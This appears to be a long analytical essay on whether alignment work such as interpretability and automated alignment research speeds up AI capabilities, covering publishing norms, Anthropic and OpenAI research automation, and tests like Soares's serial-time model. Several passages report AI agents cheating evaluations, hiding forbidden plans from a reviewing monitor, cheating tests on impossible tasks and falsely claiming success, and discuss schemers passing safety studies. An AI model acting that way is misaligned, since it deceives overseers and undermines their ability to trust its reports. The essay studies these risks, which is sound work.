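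A third commenter offered Hyena as a "probably-canonical" example, because it cites the work on induction heads and might allow models to read much longer texts. But he didn't think the argument needed an example, because interpretability can only be useful if it helps people build and steer more reliable systems, and a more reliable system is also more capable.

Hyena doesn't quite meet the challenge. Interpretability did influence it, but Poli and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results only among models without attention, and the language models they tested had fewer than a billion parameters. The sceptic was therefore right about the field's track record up to May 2023. But one would expect a weak track record from a young field that could explain very little about any model. The third commenter's argument concerns what happens if the field succeeds, and the track record provides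 little evidence about that.

### What to publish

Soares supported interpretability but didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He encouraged researchers to keep closed any work that gave them an understanding that could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. If he had magic powers of coordination, he would turn the network he suggested into a large community whose members shared results freely with each other.

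He described this community in a contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. Chan recalls that concern about H3 on Twitter prompted the discussion that led to the post. Marius Hobbhahn, his co-author, is also an alignment researcher. They distinguish three ways in which interpretability could advance capabilities:

- An attempt to make a network easier to understand could directly make it better. They knew of no case.
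- A finding could motivate capabilities work. Two papers had cited induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this to Hobbhahn and Chan.
- Tools could help engineers check more quickly whether a change to a model had worked.

They concluded that there was no general answer and proposed matching the audience to the risk. A researcher can send a private document to a few trusted people, post on an alignment forum, put a paper on a public preprint server or submit it to a conference, and each step reaches more people who care mainly about capabilities. Foundational insights about how networks work deserve the most caution, because they could change how engineers design or train models. Techniques that only detect something inside a model carry less risk, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little. They advised caution by default because nobody can take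 back an idea once it is online. They also warned that a few results account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so five harmless publications are no evidence that a major one will be harmless.

This is more practical than Soares's proposal because it doesn't need a new institution, but it depends on researchers recognising foundational insights. One commenter doubted that they could. He thought alignment and capabilities belong to a single body of knowledge, just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs, and that the field would often learn an insight's uses only years later. Justin Shovelain and Elliot McKernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, advised people to make the choice earlier, when deciding what to work on. They suggested first considering research areas with no use for capabilities, then safer topics within interpretability, and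 doing riskier work only if confident of a net benefit.

Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, interpretability researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, also put the choice of project first. Nanda thought research that would do harm if published was mostly not worth doing. He wanted a large academic field, which has to include people who are excited about capabilities, and he called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He thought beginners worried far too much, because a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough. Casper noted that making a network more interpretable usually makes it perform worse, so methods for doing this may be especially worth publishing.

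Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher they asked, disagreed about where the field was heading. He thought alignment required understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and he expected such understanding to massively improve capabilities. He therefore wanted alignment groups to set up confidentiality agreements and ways of sharing secrets before they needed them.

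### How much secrecy costs

One defender of openness, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, argued that publishing helps interpretability far more than capabilities because far fewer people work on it. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. He argued that capabilities are easier to improve and have more people working on them, so any finding useful for both will mostly serve capabilities. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be extremely valuable.

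The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show which case is the real one. The same critic pointed out that interpretability had also led to few alignment methods. His main example was activation addition, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal signals. He wanted interpretability to focus on what models value. Others answered that narrowly targeted research can't reveal problems nobody knew about.

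The forum writer 1a3orn made the strongest case against secrecy. He argued that people who think one great insight will solve interpretability underestimate the harm secrecy does, because the field also produces tools, and "technology becomes good because it is used". Thousands of users improve a software library by complaining, fixing small faults and adding features, and a closed group can't replace them. He would accept capabilities arriving six months early over a five-year period if everyone could then look inside their models. That is a 10 percent speed-up, and another commenter thought publishing norms could change the pace of capabilities by about that much. Both figures are guesses, but because they are similar, the two sides seem to disagree mainly about how much the tools would help.

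Soares's closed community would also have had a problem with membership, because Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. Commenters argued over whether its interpretability team felt pressure to produce results that would help the rest of the company. Even without such pressure, team members who joined would have had to keep useful findings from their own colleagues.

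### Ideas that others will find anyway

Byrnes proposed a rule for ideas about AI that would be important if true and that people would have to discover on the way to AGI. He keeps such an idea to himself, because he expects someone else to publish it sooner or later, and waits until then to discuss the alignment research that depends on it. He called this a clear win and said he does it all the time.

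Christiano defended RLHF partly by arguing that others would have developed it anyway. Byrnes starts from the same premise and concludes that one should wait. Waiting is easier to defend when the idea has no use until someone builds AGI with it, because alignment researchers will still get it eventually and capabilities researchers won't get it early. But in the meantime fewer people can work on its safety implications, which matters a great deal if some of that work can't be sped up by adding people later. Byrnes decides case by case. He finds this "super annoying and stressful" and never knows whether he has decided correctly, but he still thinks it far better than a blanket policy.

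Chain-of-thought prompting, Conjecture's example of a trick that few people knew at first, is close to a test of the rule. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for early experiments with GPT-3, reportedly knew the trick early and didn't publicise it. Others found it anyway, as Byrnes would predict. Nobody has measured how much the delay slowed capabilities, and researchers get little credit for choosing not to publish. Not publicising the trick also delayed safety research, because monitoring a model's written reasoning later became one of the main ways to check what it is doing.

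Describing the methods of a safety test can spread an idea, as may have happened with ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and AutoGPT. The system card, OpenAI's public safety report on GPT-4, explained how the testers had put the model in a loop in which it could run code, reason in steps and delegate tasks to copies of itself. The reader who raised the case under Soares's post estimated that leaving out the description would have gained a few weeks at most. But the testers could have reported what GPT-4 managed to do and given the details of the loop only to people who needed to check the result, with very little loss to safety.

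### Interpretability in model training since 2023

Researchers have continued to publish interpretability research openly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. They include Bushnaq, Casper and Nanda, who had disagreed about how dangerous success in the field would be.

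Meanwhile the list of possible spillovers has grown. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements", and gives attention sinks as an example. These are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a lot of attention whatever they mean, apparently because an attention head has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025 include a learned adjustment that lets a head attend to almost nothing. This example answers the request for one better than Hyena did, because a leading company has used the idea in a released model.

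However, it counts only if interpretability is defined broadly. *Assessing skeptical views* acknowledges that such improvements may come from informal analysis guided by intuition and trial and error, which engineers would do even if safety researchers had never studied the inside of models. But it also urges the field to look for methods in which analysis leads clearly to improvement. Hobbhahn and Chan had warned in 2023 that interpretability might have done little for capabilities only because it lagged too far behind the best models to be useful.

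## Using AI systems to do alignment research

An interpretability finding speeds up capabilities only if engineers notice it and find a use for it. An AI system that does alignment research is a more direct problem for the norm, because its owner can move it to capabilities research by giving it different instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic are building such systems anyway, and some safety researchers see them as the best chance of solving alignment in time.

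### The plan

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version of the plan before criticising it. They work at AISI, the British institute that Irving, one of the four, joined after DeepMind. The plan relies on agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a code editor.

1. Researchers build agents that can write code, run experiments and design safety tests. They confirm that these agents aren't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
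2. The agents help collect evidence about whether the next, more capable generation is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the company deploys that generation, which then helps to assess the one after it.
3. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over the main responsibility for the research.

At each round, the agents and their human colleagues have to estimate

$$P(\text{agent } N+1 \text{ is not scheming}\mid \text{evidence})$$

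Supporters hope that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that agent $N$ can do the research needed to align agent $N+1$.

Even the first step requires an agent that can form a hypothesis, write training code, run an experiment and interpret the result, which are most of the skills of a capabilities researcher. OpenAI gives alignment as one of its reasons for automating research, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". An automated alignment researcher can equally do capabilities research.

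### Anthropic's test on ten known faults

Agents can already do part of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents each tried to fix one of ten faults in a small open model. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

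Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then saw its score, shared the result with the other four and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Three to five tests measured each fault. For each test $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

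$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that improved results on four tests and left the fifth unchanged scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

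Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven, which took them 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

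The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. Failing this way is easy, because a flat result on one test reduces the whole score to zero and the researchers had no second attempt. The comparison therefore shows the value of being able to try many ideas easily, but it is little evidence of who has better ideas. These differences don't as easily explain a second result. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well.

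Monitors also caught the agents cheating 39 times across 1,601 methods. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. A few agents tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed their code. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

Another experiment came closer to the plan of having a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours building training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on this same audit, so some of the gain may be specific to it.

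Only the tests in this procedure are specific to safety. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so someone could replace the tests with ones for mathematics or programming, and the same agents would search for ways to make models more capable. The harm from publishing is probably small, since a company with agents this good can build its own version. But Hobbhahn and Chan would have sent this kind of result to a smaller audience first.

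### How much of the research AI systems do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* None of the work was at AL5, but more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, which includes tasks where Claude does large parts under close direction.

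The 26 percent figure relies on Claude's assessment of its own contribution. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of categories, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Even if the levels are right, they measure how the company divides its work, and a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without finishing its next model any sooner.

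That month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

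People still steered the agents a lot. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because research has many possible bottlenecks. That same weekend, its chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

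### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Faster research becomes a much larger danger if it feeds on itself, so that each generation of AI shortens the time needed to build the next. Suppose the first generation takes $T$ years and every later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. An unlimited number of generations would then fit into

$$\frac{T}{1-r}$$

years, which is five years if $T$ is one year and $r$ is 0.8. If the tools give only a single boost, every generation takes 0.8 years and progress is faster but doesn't run away. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know how long successive generations take when computing power stays the same. Neither company has published that. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

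There is some evidence of a brake. When a tool speeds up a share $p$ of a job by a factor $k$, the whole job goes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

which engineers call Amdahl's law. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because a share of tasks isn't a share of time. Anthropic has already run into the effect: people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and people still set the direction. It treats full self-improvement as a separate scenario.

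Nobody has shown a self-sustaining acceleration, but outsiders would have trouble detecting one. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public tests can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. But METR (2026), which grew out of ARC Evals, reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on gave little information about the overall risk, and Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially well before it automates all of it.

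### The case for the plan

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is one of the plan's most careful defenders. Aligning very capable AI may take a lot of difficult research in a short time, and there are few people to do it. In early 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that there were about 300 full-time alignment researchers, and training more takes years. If AI systems speed up capabilities research while people still do alignment research without them, alignment will fall further behind every year. Only AI labour could grow as fast as the problem, and a company that owns it can direct it to safety research.

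Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, added that people only need to align a system that is somewhat better than they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Its most urgent job, in his view, would be to make its successor more aligned than itself. He expected people to be able to supervise the system because checking research is generally easier than producing it.

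This is a better argument than the older claim that safety researchers need strong models to study, because the models now do some of the research. It also suggests a new drawback to the norm. An alignment researcher who refused to do capabilities research in 2020 gave up some experiments, but under this plan the same refusal could mean giving up most of the labour the field will ever have.

### The case against it

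Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime writer on AI risk, put the main objection to Carlsmith, which is that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. A company can check capabilities research against objective measures, ultimately revenue or the output of chip factories, while people have to rely on their own judgement to assess alignment, and that judgement may be faulty. Capabilities researchers can also try again after a failure, while alignment researchers may not be able to. If this asymmetry is inherent in the two problems, working harder on automating alignment won't remove it. Meanwhile, the people least worried about it will advance capabilities as fast as they can, so Dai concluded that society would need norms or laws against doing that.

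Carlsmith basically agreed. He thought it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate, and he considered restraint on capabilities extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds. The plan's defender and its critic both support the norm and differ mainly in how much they expect from the agents.

Bowkis and colleagues explain in more detail why checking is hard. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify the answer, from fuzzy ones, where they can't specify what a good answer is. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, and alignment research has many of them. Researchers can't put an AI system in a situation where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty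 on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the system they care about.

Training on human approval makes this worse, as can happen in RLHF, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch most of this. Bowkis and colleagues worry that later agents will make mistakes nobody notices, even when they aren't scheming.

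They also point to a problem with adding up evidence. Say that ten studies each find an agent safe, that each finding is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming, and that the odds were even to begin with. If the studies are independent, the odds that it is scheming fall to 1 in $3^{10}$, or about 1 in 59,000. But all ten may rest on one shared assumption, with a chance $\varepsilon$ of being false, and a schemer may pass every study if it is. The odds are then

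$$\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,3^{-10}$$

to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 10 percent, that is about 1 in 10, however many more studies the agents produce. The numbers are invented, but agents that share their training are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce studies by the thousand. Cheap labour is the plan's main attraction, and here it mostly adds false confidence.

Chen and colleagues don't refute this. They chose faults that existing tests can measure because the scores can show whether a fix works, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of going beyond such faults. They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities even with the agents' help. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when each experiment takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

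Richard Ngo objects to the basic idea of the plan. In *What just happened?* he calls making models better at alignment research "obviously extremely similar" to making them better at capabilities research. Supporters answer that the two skills might turn out to be separate, and that the work matters if they are. Ngo doubts that this justifies the side effects. He can easily imagine that people trying to automate alignment research a few years earlier would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, especially if they had aimed at better conceptual thinking. This is speculation, but the difficulty is real, since conceptual thinking is what the agents most need for the fuzzy tasks.

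The remedies have the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to develop scalable oversight, methods such as debate that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Ngo thinks the lack of a way to grade such work may be the next big obstacle to more capable AI. He expects oversight methods to become good enough to create training data for current models, but not to control much stronger ones. If he is right, the research that would make automated alignment trustworthy would first improve AI companies' products.

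A team whose agents double the speed of alignment research will also be tempted to build a slightly stronger model that might increase it tenfold. Each step looks like a safety measure, and the plan has no natural point at which to stop making the agents more capable.

### Directing the labour to safety

The plan's supporters need some reason to expect that agents will help alignment more than capabilities. One possibility is to give agents tasks whose results have limited value to a team that wants a more capable model, such as turning a newly found failure into a realistic test or looking for ways around a monitoring system. Chen and colleagues propose several projects of this kind. But they also propose a model that predicts whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it, which a capabilities team would want at least as much as an alignment team. The skills needed for alignment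 tasks will usually be general, so the tasks have to be ones whose results are useful mainly for alignment.

A company can also *reserve computing power*. If it gives a share $s$ of its AI labour to safety, and the agents multiply the productivity of safety work by $a$ and of capabilities work by $c$, then safety progress relative to capabilities progress is proportional to

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a}{c}$$

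AI agents that help safety and capabilities research equally don't change the balance between them. If the agents help capabilities research twice as much, a company that used to devote 6 percent of its research effort to safety has to devote about 11 percent to keep the same balance.

Anthropic's actual figures are close to these. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research went to safety, as did about 12 percent of the part used for research done by AI. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities research when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. It also said the figures understate its safety effort because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models. Still, about 88 percent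 of the computing power for AI-run research went to work that Anthropic didn't count as safety, and its founders had left OpenAI over this concern.

A company can measure how much computing power it reserves for safety research, as Anthropic has now done, but it may not keep a promise to reserve it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, and it disbanded the team within a year. Researchers can also work around partial limits. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training runs it analysed fell by 59 percent within a week, but researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by moving computing power to other models. A share for safety therefore has to apply to the company's total computing power, or the capabilities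 work will continue on other models.

*Restricted access* would let only safety teams use the best agents, at least for the first few months. This would give alignment a head start, which a fixed share of computing power doesn't. It would also be expensive, because the agents are general models that a company wants to sell and use everywhere. Neither company has described such a rule. Outside researchers would need access too, or only people whose employer decides what they work on would get the head start.

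### Using an agent or training a better one

A ban on any contribution to capabilities would rule out the first step of the plan, because an agent that can do alignment research is itself a new capability. It would probably also rule out Chen and colleagues' experiment, since customers prefer a model that invents fewer facts. But only people who worry about the danger would obey the ban. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have their agents and would use them almost entirely for capabilities research.

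A ban on direct frontier work allows the main experiment, in which an existing model repaired much smaller ones. The ban is harder to apply to people who build the next research agent, because they are advancing the frontier on purpose but can claim Soares's exemption by calling the agent an alignment researcher. OpenAI says one system can do both alignment and capabilities research, and by that reasoning nearly its whole automation programme would be exempt.

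Judging the cases separately is more useful, because using an agent and training a better one have very different effects. An alignment team that uses an agent its company has already built adds little to capabilities, and if it declines, someone else will use the computing power. Training a model to be a better researcher adds a great deal, so the people who do it should be able to say which skill they are improving, why it will help capabilities teams less than alignment teams, and what share of the resulting labour will go to safety. The distinction holds only while the two activities are separate. If a company trains its next model on records of its agents' alignment research, the team that used the agents has also helped to train that model.

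## Tests for whether research helps safety more than capabilities

Anyone who trains a better research agent for the sake of alignment is claiming that the agent will help alignment more than capabilities. People make the same claim about interpretability and training on human feedback, usually based on intuition. Since 2022, several researchers have proposed ways to test such claims.

### Soares's serial-time model

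Soares sometimes heard researchers say that their work advances capabilities but does good on balance because it advances alignment more. In 2022 he replied that most such work does more harm than good, and he used a toy model to explain why. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces. People can work on all four at once, but they can't finish any of them faster.

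If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers have one year to spare. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves them 24 years, one fewer than they need, so they fail even if the project does all 900 person-years of the parallel work. They could have found that labour elsewhere, but they have no way to replace the lost time.

If AGI is 40 years away, the same project leaves 38 years. The serial pieces still take 25, so the two lost years cost nothing and the extra labour is pure gain. In general, let AGI be $T$ years away and let the longest serial piece take $S$ years. A project that costs $d$ years turns success into failure only if

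$$0\leq T-S<d$$

The difference $T-S$ is the slack, which is one year in the first case and 15 in the second. If AGI is only 20 years away, the slack is negative and the researchers would have failed anyway, so in this model the project does no harm.

Nobody knows the slack, but we can estimate the risk from a range of dates. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. Losing two years is fatal if AGI would otherwise have come between 25 and 27 years from now, and the probability of that is 2/40, or 5 percent. Losing four days, roughly Christiano's guess for his own work, is fatal with a probability of about 0.03 percent. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe would rule out most projects, but a 0.03 percent chance might be acceptable for a modest gain. When the date is uncertain, the model therefore gives a risk for each year lost, here 2.5 percentage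 points, and someone still has to weigh that risk against the project's benefit.

Parallel labour can also be the scarce resource. If AGI is 40 years away and only 20 people are available for the parallel pieces, they can complete at most 800 of the 900 person-years needed. A project that brought AGI two years closer but did 250 person-years of this work would let them finish in time. Soares was confident that the real field is short of serial time instead.

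Soares's rule of thumb was that observing how present systems behave is easy to divide among many people, while finding the right concepts is hard to divide and may have to wait for a new generation of researchers who learn a flawed theory while young and then see past it. He imagined a capabilities researcher who promises to stop just before AGI and expects the world's best minds to take up alignment then. He answered that if the field has to rebuild its concepts three times, it can hardly do so in five years, however many people join.

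Even so, he didn't want to stop all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He was much more positive about theoretical work on agents, because he thought it made progress on the serial part and the people who do it don't publish record-breaking systems. This is close to the research his own institute did. He may have been right, but other researchers would classify the work differently and could use the same model to defend their own research.

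### Objections to the model

One reader asked Soares for a similar model of building AGI. If that work also has serial and parallel parts, a researcher who speeds up only the parallel part doesn't bring AGI closer. The reader suspected that Soares thought little serial research remained before AGI. The question matters because the toy model assumes that two years are lost. If the date of AGI depends mainly on how fast companies can build chip factories, for example, a better training method might barely change it.

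Another reader noticed that Soares drew his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, where work is unusually serial, and said that engineers can divide their work much more easily, as they did during wars. Someone replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Since then, Anthropic's agents have repaired ten known faults in small models by trying many methods in parallel, which is the kind of engineering the reader described. But researchers could already measure those faults, and the reply was about problems they can't yet specify.

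A third objection is that stronger models can also speed up serial research. Parts of interpretability may have to happen in sequence, and some can't begin until a suitable model exists. The reader who raised this objection noted that people can't make sense of the filters in a small network trained on handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret those in a deep network trained on photographs. Suppose a stronger model shortens the longest serial piece by $s$ years and brings AGI $d$ years closer. When slack is short, building the model helps if $s>d$. This is the kind of comparison Soares had rejected, but made in calendar years instead of person-years.

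Several readers wanted more numbers. One wrote that nearly every action affects timelines a little, and that its effect on the attitudes of the people who will build AI may matter more. He cared most about how long humanity has between understanding roughly what AGI will look like and facing strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of this period is worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. He thought that keeping real systems close to what is technically possible might lengthen it. Another reader asked why capabilities work by people who care about alignment wouldn't just bring both dates forward.

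Another reader couldn't decide how to classify RLHF, debate and iterated amplification, which are on the main path of some alignment plans but use up serial time that other plans need. The model can't settle this, because it applies only once people agree on what the 1,000 person-years consist of. It does refute the common defence that a large gain in alignment labour by itself justifies a loss of time. It could support a ban on shortening timelines only if people knew that the slack was small.

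### Measuring both effects in each paper

In the same discussion, an employee of Dan Hendrycks recommended *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which has a similar aim but different reasons. It is written for machine learning researchers in general, and its test doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers who propose a safety method to measure its effect on both safety and something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy at recognising photographs or the score in Atari games. They would prefer safety research not to advance capabilities at all, but if it does, they want it to improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

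They judge a method against what would have happened by default. Anomaly detection, for instance, means noticing when an input is unlike anything a model has seen before. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at it, without any special effort. In symbols, suppose a safety score usually rises by $b$ points for each point of general ability. A method that adds $\Delta s$ points of safety and $\Delta c$ points of ability then beats the usual trend by

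$$\Delta s-b\,\Delta c$$

If $b$ is 0.5, a method that adds 4 points of safety and 2 of ability is 3 points ahead of the trend. A method that adds 4 points of safety and 10 of ability is 1 point behind it, even though both scores have improved. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot anomaly detection against accuracy and find that researchers can improve anomaly detection without changing accuracy much.

They also reject the argument that safety researchers need to advance capabilities to have something to study, because the rest of the field will advance them anyway and plenty of neglected safety problems don't require it. They doubt that a well-meaning company could reliably stay ahead of everyone else. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an AI safety textbook, now teaches students to watch for the same side effects.

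### The worksheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned these ideas into a worksheet of 15 questions that researchers can attach to a paper. The first eight concern the work's long-term effect on advanced AI. Four of them call for written answers:

- how the work should reduce existential risk
- which dangers it addresses directly
- which it affects indirectly, for example by making safety features cheaper
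- in what future situation it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life

The other four are boxes that researchers tick if the work has a possible weakness. The results may rest on strong assumptions or small-scale tests. Perhaps no practical system could ever do much better than people at the task. The approach may depend on people being reliable, or it may reduce performance so much that competing companies would drop it.

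The next six questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities.

| Question | Reason for asking it |
|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Researchers have to make the case, ideally by showing that the externality is negligible |
| How could it hasten general capabilities or existential risk? | They have to look for drawbacks themselves |
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | A yes is some evidence of an externality |
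| Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions? | A yes weakens the case that it has no externality |
| In people, does the ability go with general intelligence or education? | Humans give a hint as to whether a skill is separate from intelligence |
| Does it improve safety by advancing other capabilities or the study of AI? | Hendrycks and Mazeika think researchers have enough to do without taking this route |

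The last question leaves room for clarifications. No single answer is meant to be decisive.

One of the completed examples is adversarial training, in which engineers train an image classifier on pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect such methods to help because a powerful AI system might look for flaws in the measure of success it is given, much as the attacker looks for flaws in the classifier. The method makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train, so it has no apparent externality but gets a tick for competitive pressure. They mention that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but don't count this against the paper because it was a one-off improvement and not part of the work. This is a fair way to judge a paper's own results, but it leaves out what other people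 do with the idea, which is much of what supporters of the norm worry about.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, completed the worksheet for their own research on reward modelling, the part of RLHF that turns human judgements into scores. RLHF usually treats all raters as equally reliable, but Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four raters with different areas of expertise. They kept RLHF's usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers one behaviour to another, but multiplied the difference in quality by the rater's expertise on that comparison, so a rater with no expertise would guess at random. In a simulated walking task, the program's average reward was 259 when it asked a rater at random and 890 when it always asked the rater with the most expertise. The program had to know each rater's expertise in advance, which it couldn't with real people.

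Daniels-Koch and Freedman write that reward modelling has already improved language models, and that improving it further may hasten both capabilities and existential risk and let less skilled people train AI for harmful purposes. In the work's defence, they say that they mostly described a problem, using very small simulations, and that better reward models could help AI systems do safety research, where success is hard to specify. They expect a net benefit but aren't certain of it. They add that the details of their project are unlikely to outweigh anyone's strong views on reward modelling as a whole.

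This is the same disagreement Christiano and Habryka had, and filling in the worksheet didn't resolve it. A conference could still require the worksheet, because organisers can easily check that researchers have answered the questions, and later readers can compare the answers with what happened. It would work badly as a pass/fail test, since the researchers grade themselves. If a single tick disqualified a paper, the question about helpfulness and clear instructions would rule out nearly all work on RLHF, as would a ban on any contribution to capabilities.

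Measured scores can also miss a large externality. The InstructGPT paper reported that RLHF lowered the model's scores on some public language benchmarks until the researchers adjusted the training. RLHF would have looked harmless by those scores, yet it helped make the product that brought billions of dollars into AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected this kind of training to advance capabilities because users prefer smarter models, but measurement was supposed to replace that kind of reasoning. A before-and-after test would also have missed the discovery of induction heads, which changed no model's score but later influenced the design of Hyena.

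### How the Safetywashing study works

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

They first needed a single number for each model's ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

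$$c_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j$$

This number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores on the 12 tests, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the group, scored 4.85, and a tiny version of Qwen-1.5 scored −7.56.

Next Ren and colleagues put the models in order of capability and in order of safety, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. When no models are tied, it equals

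$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

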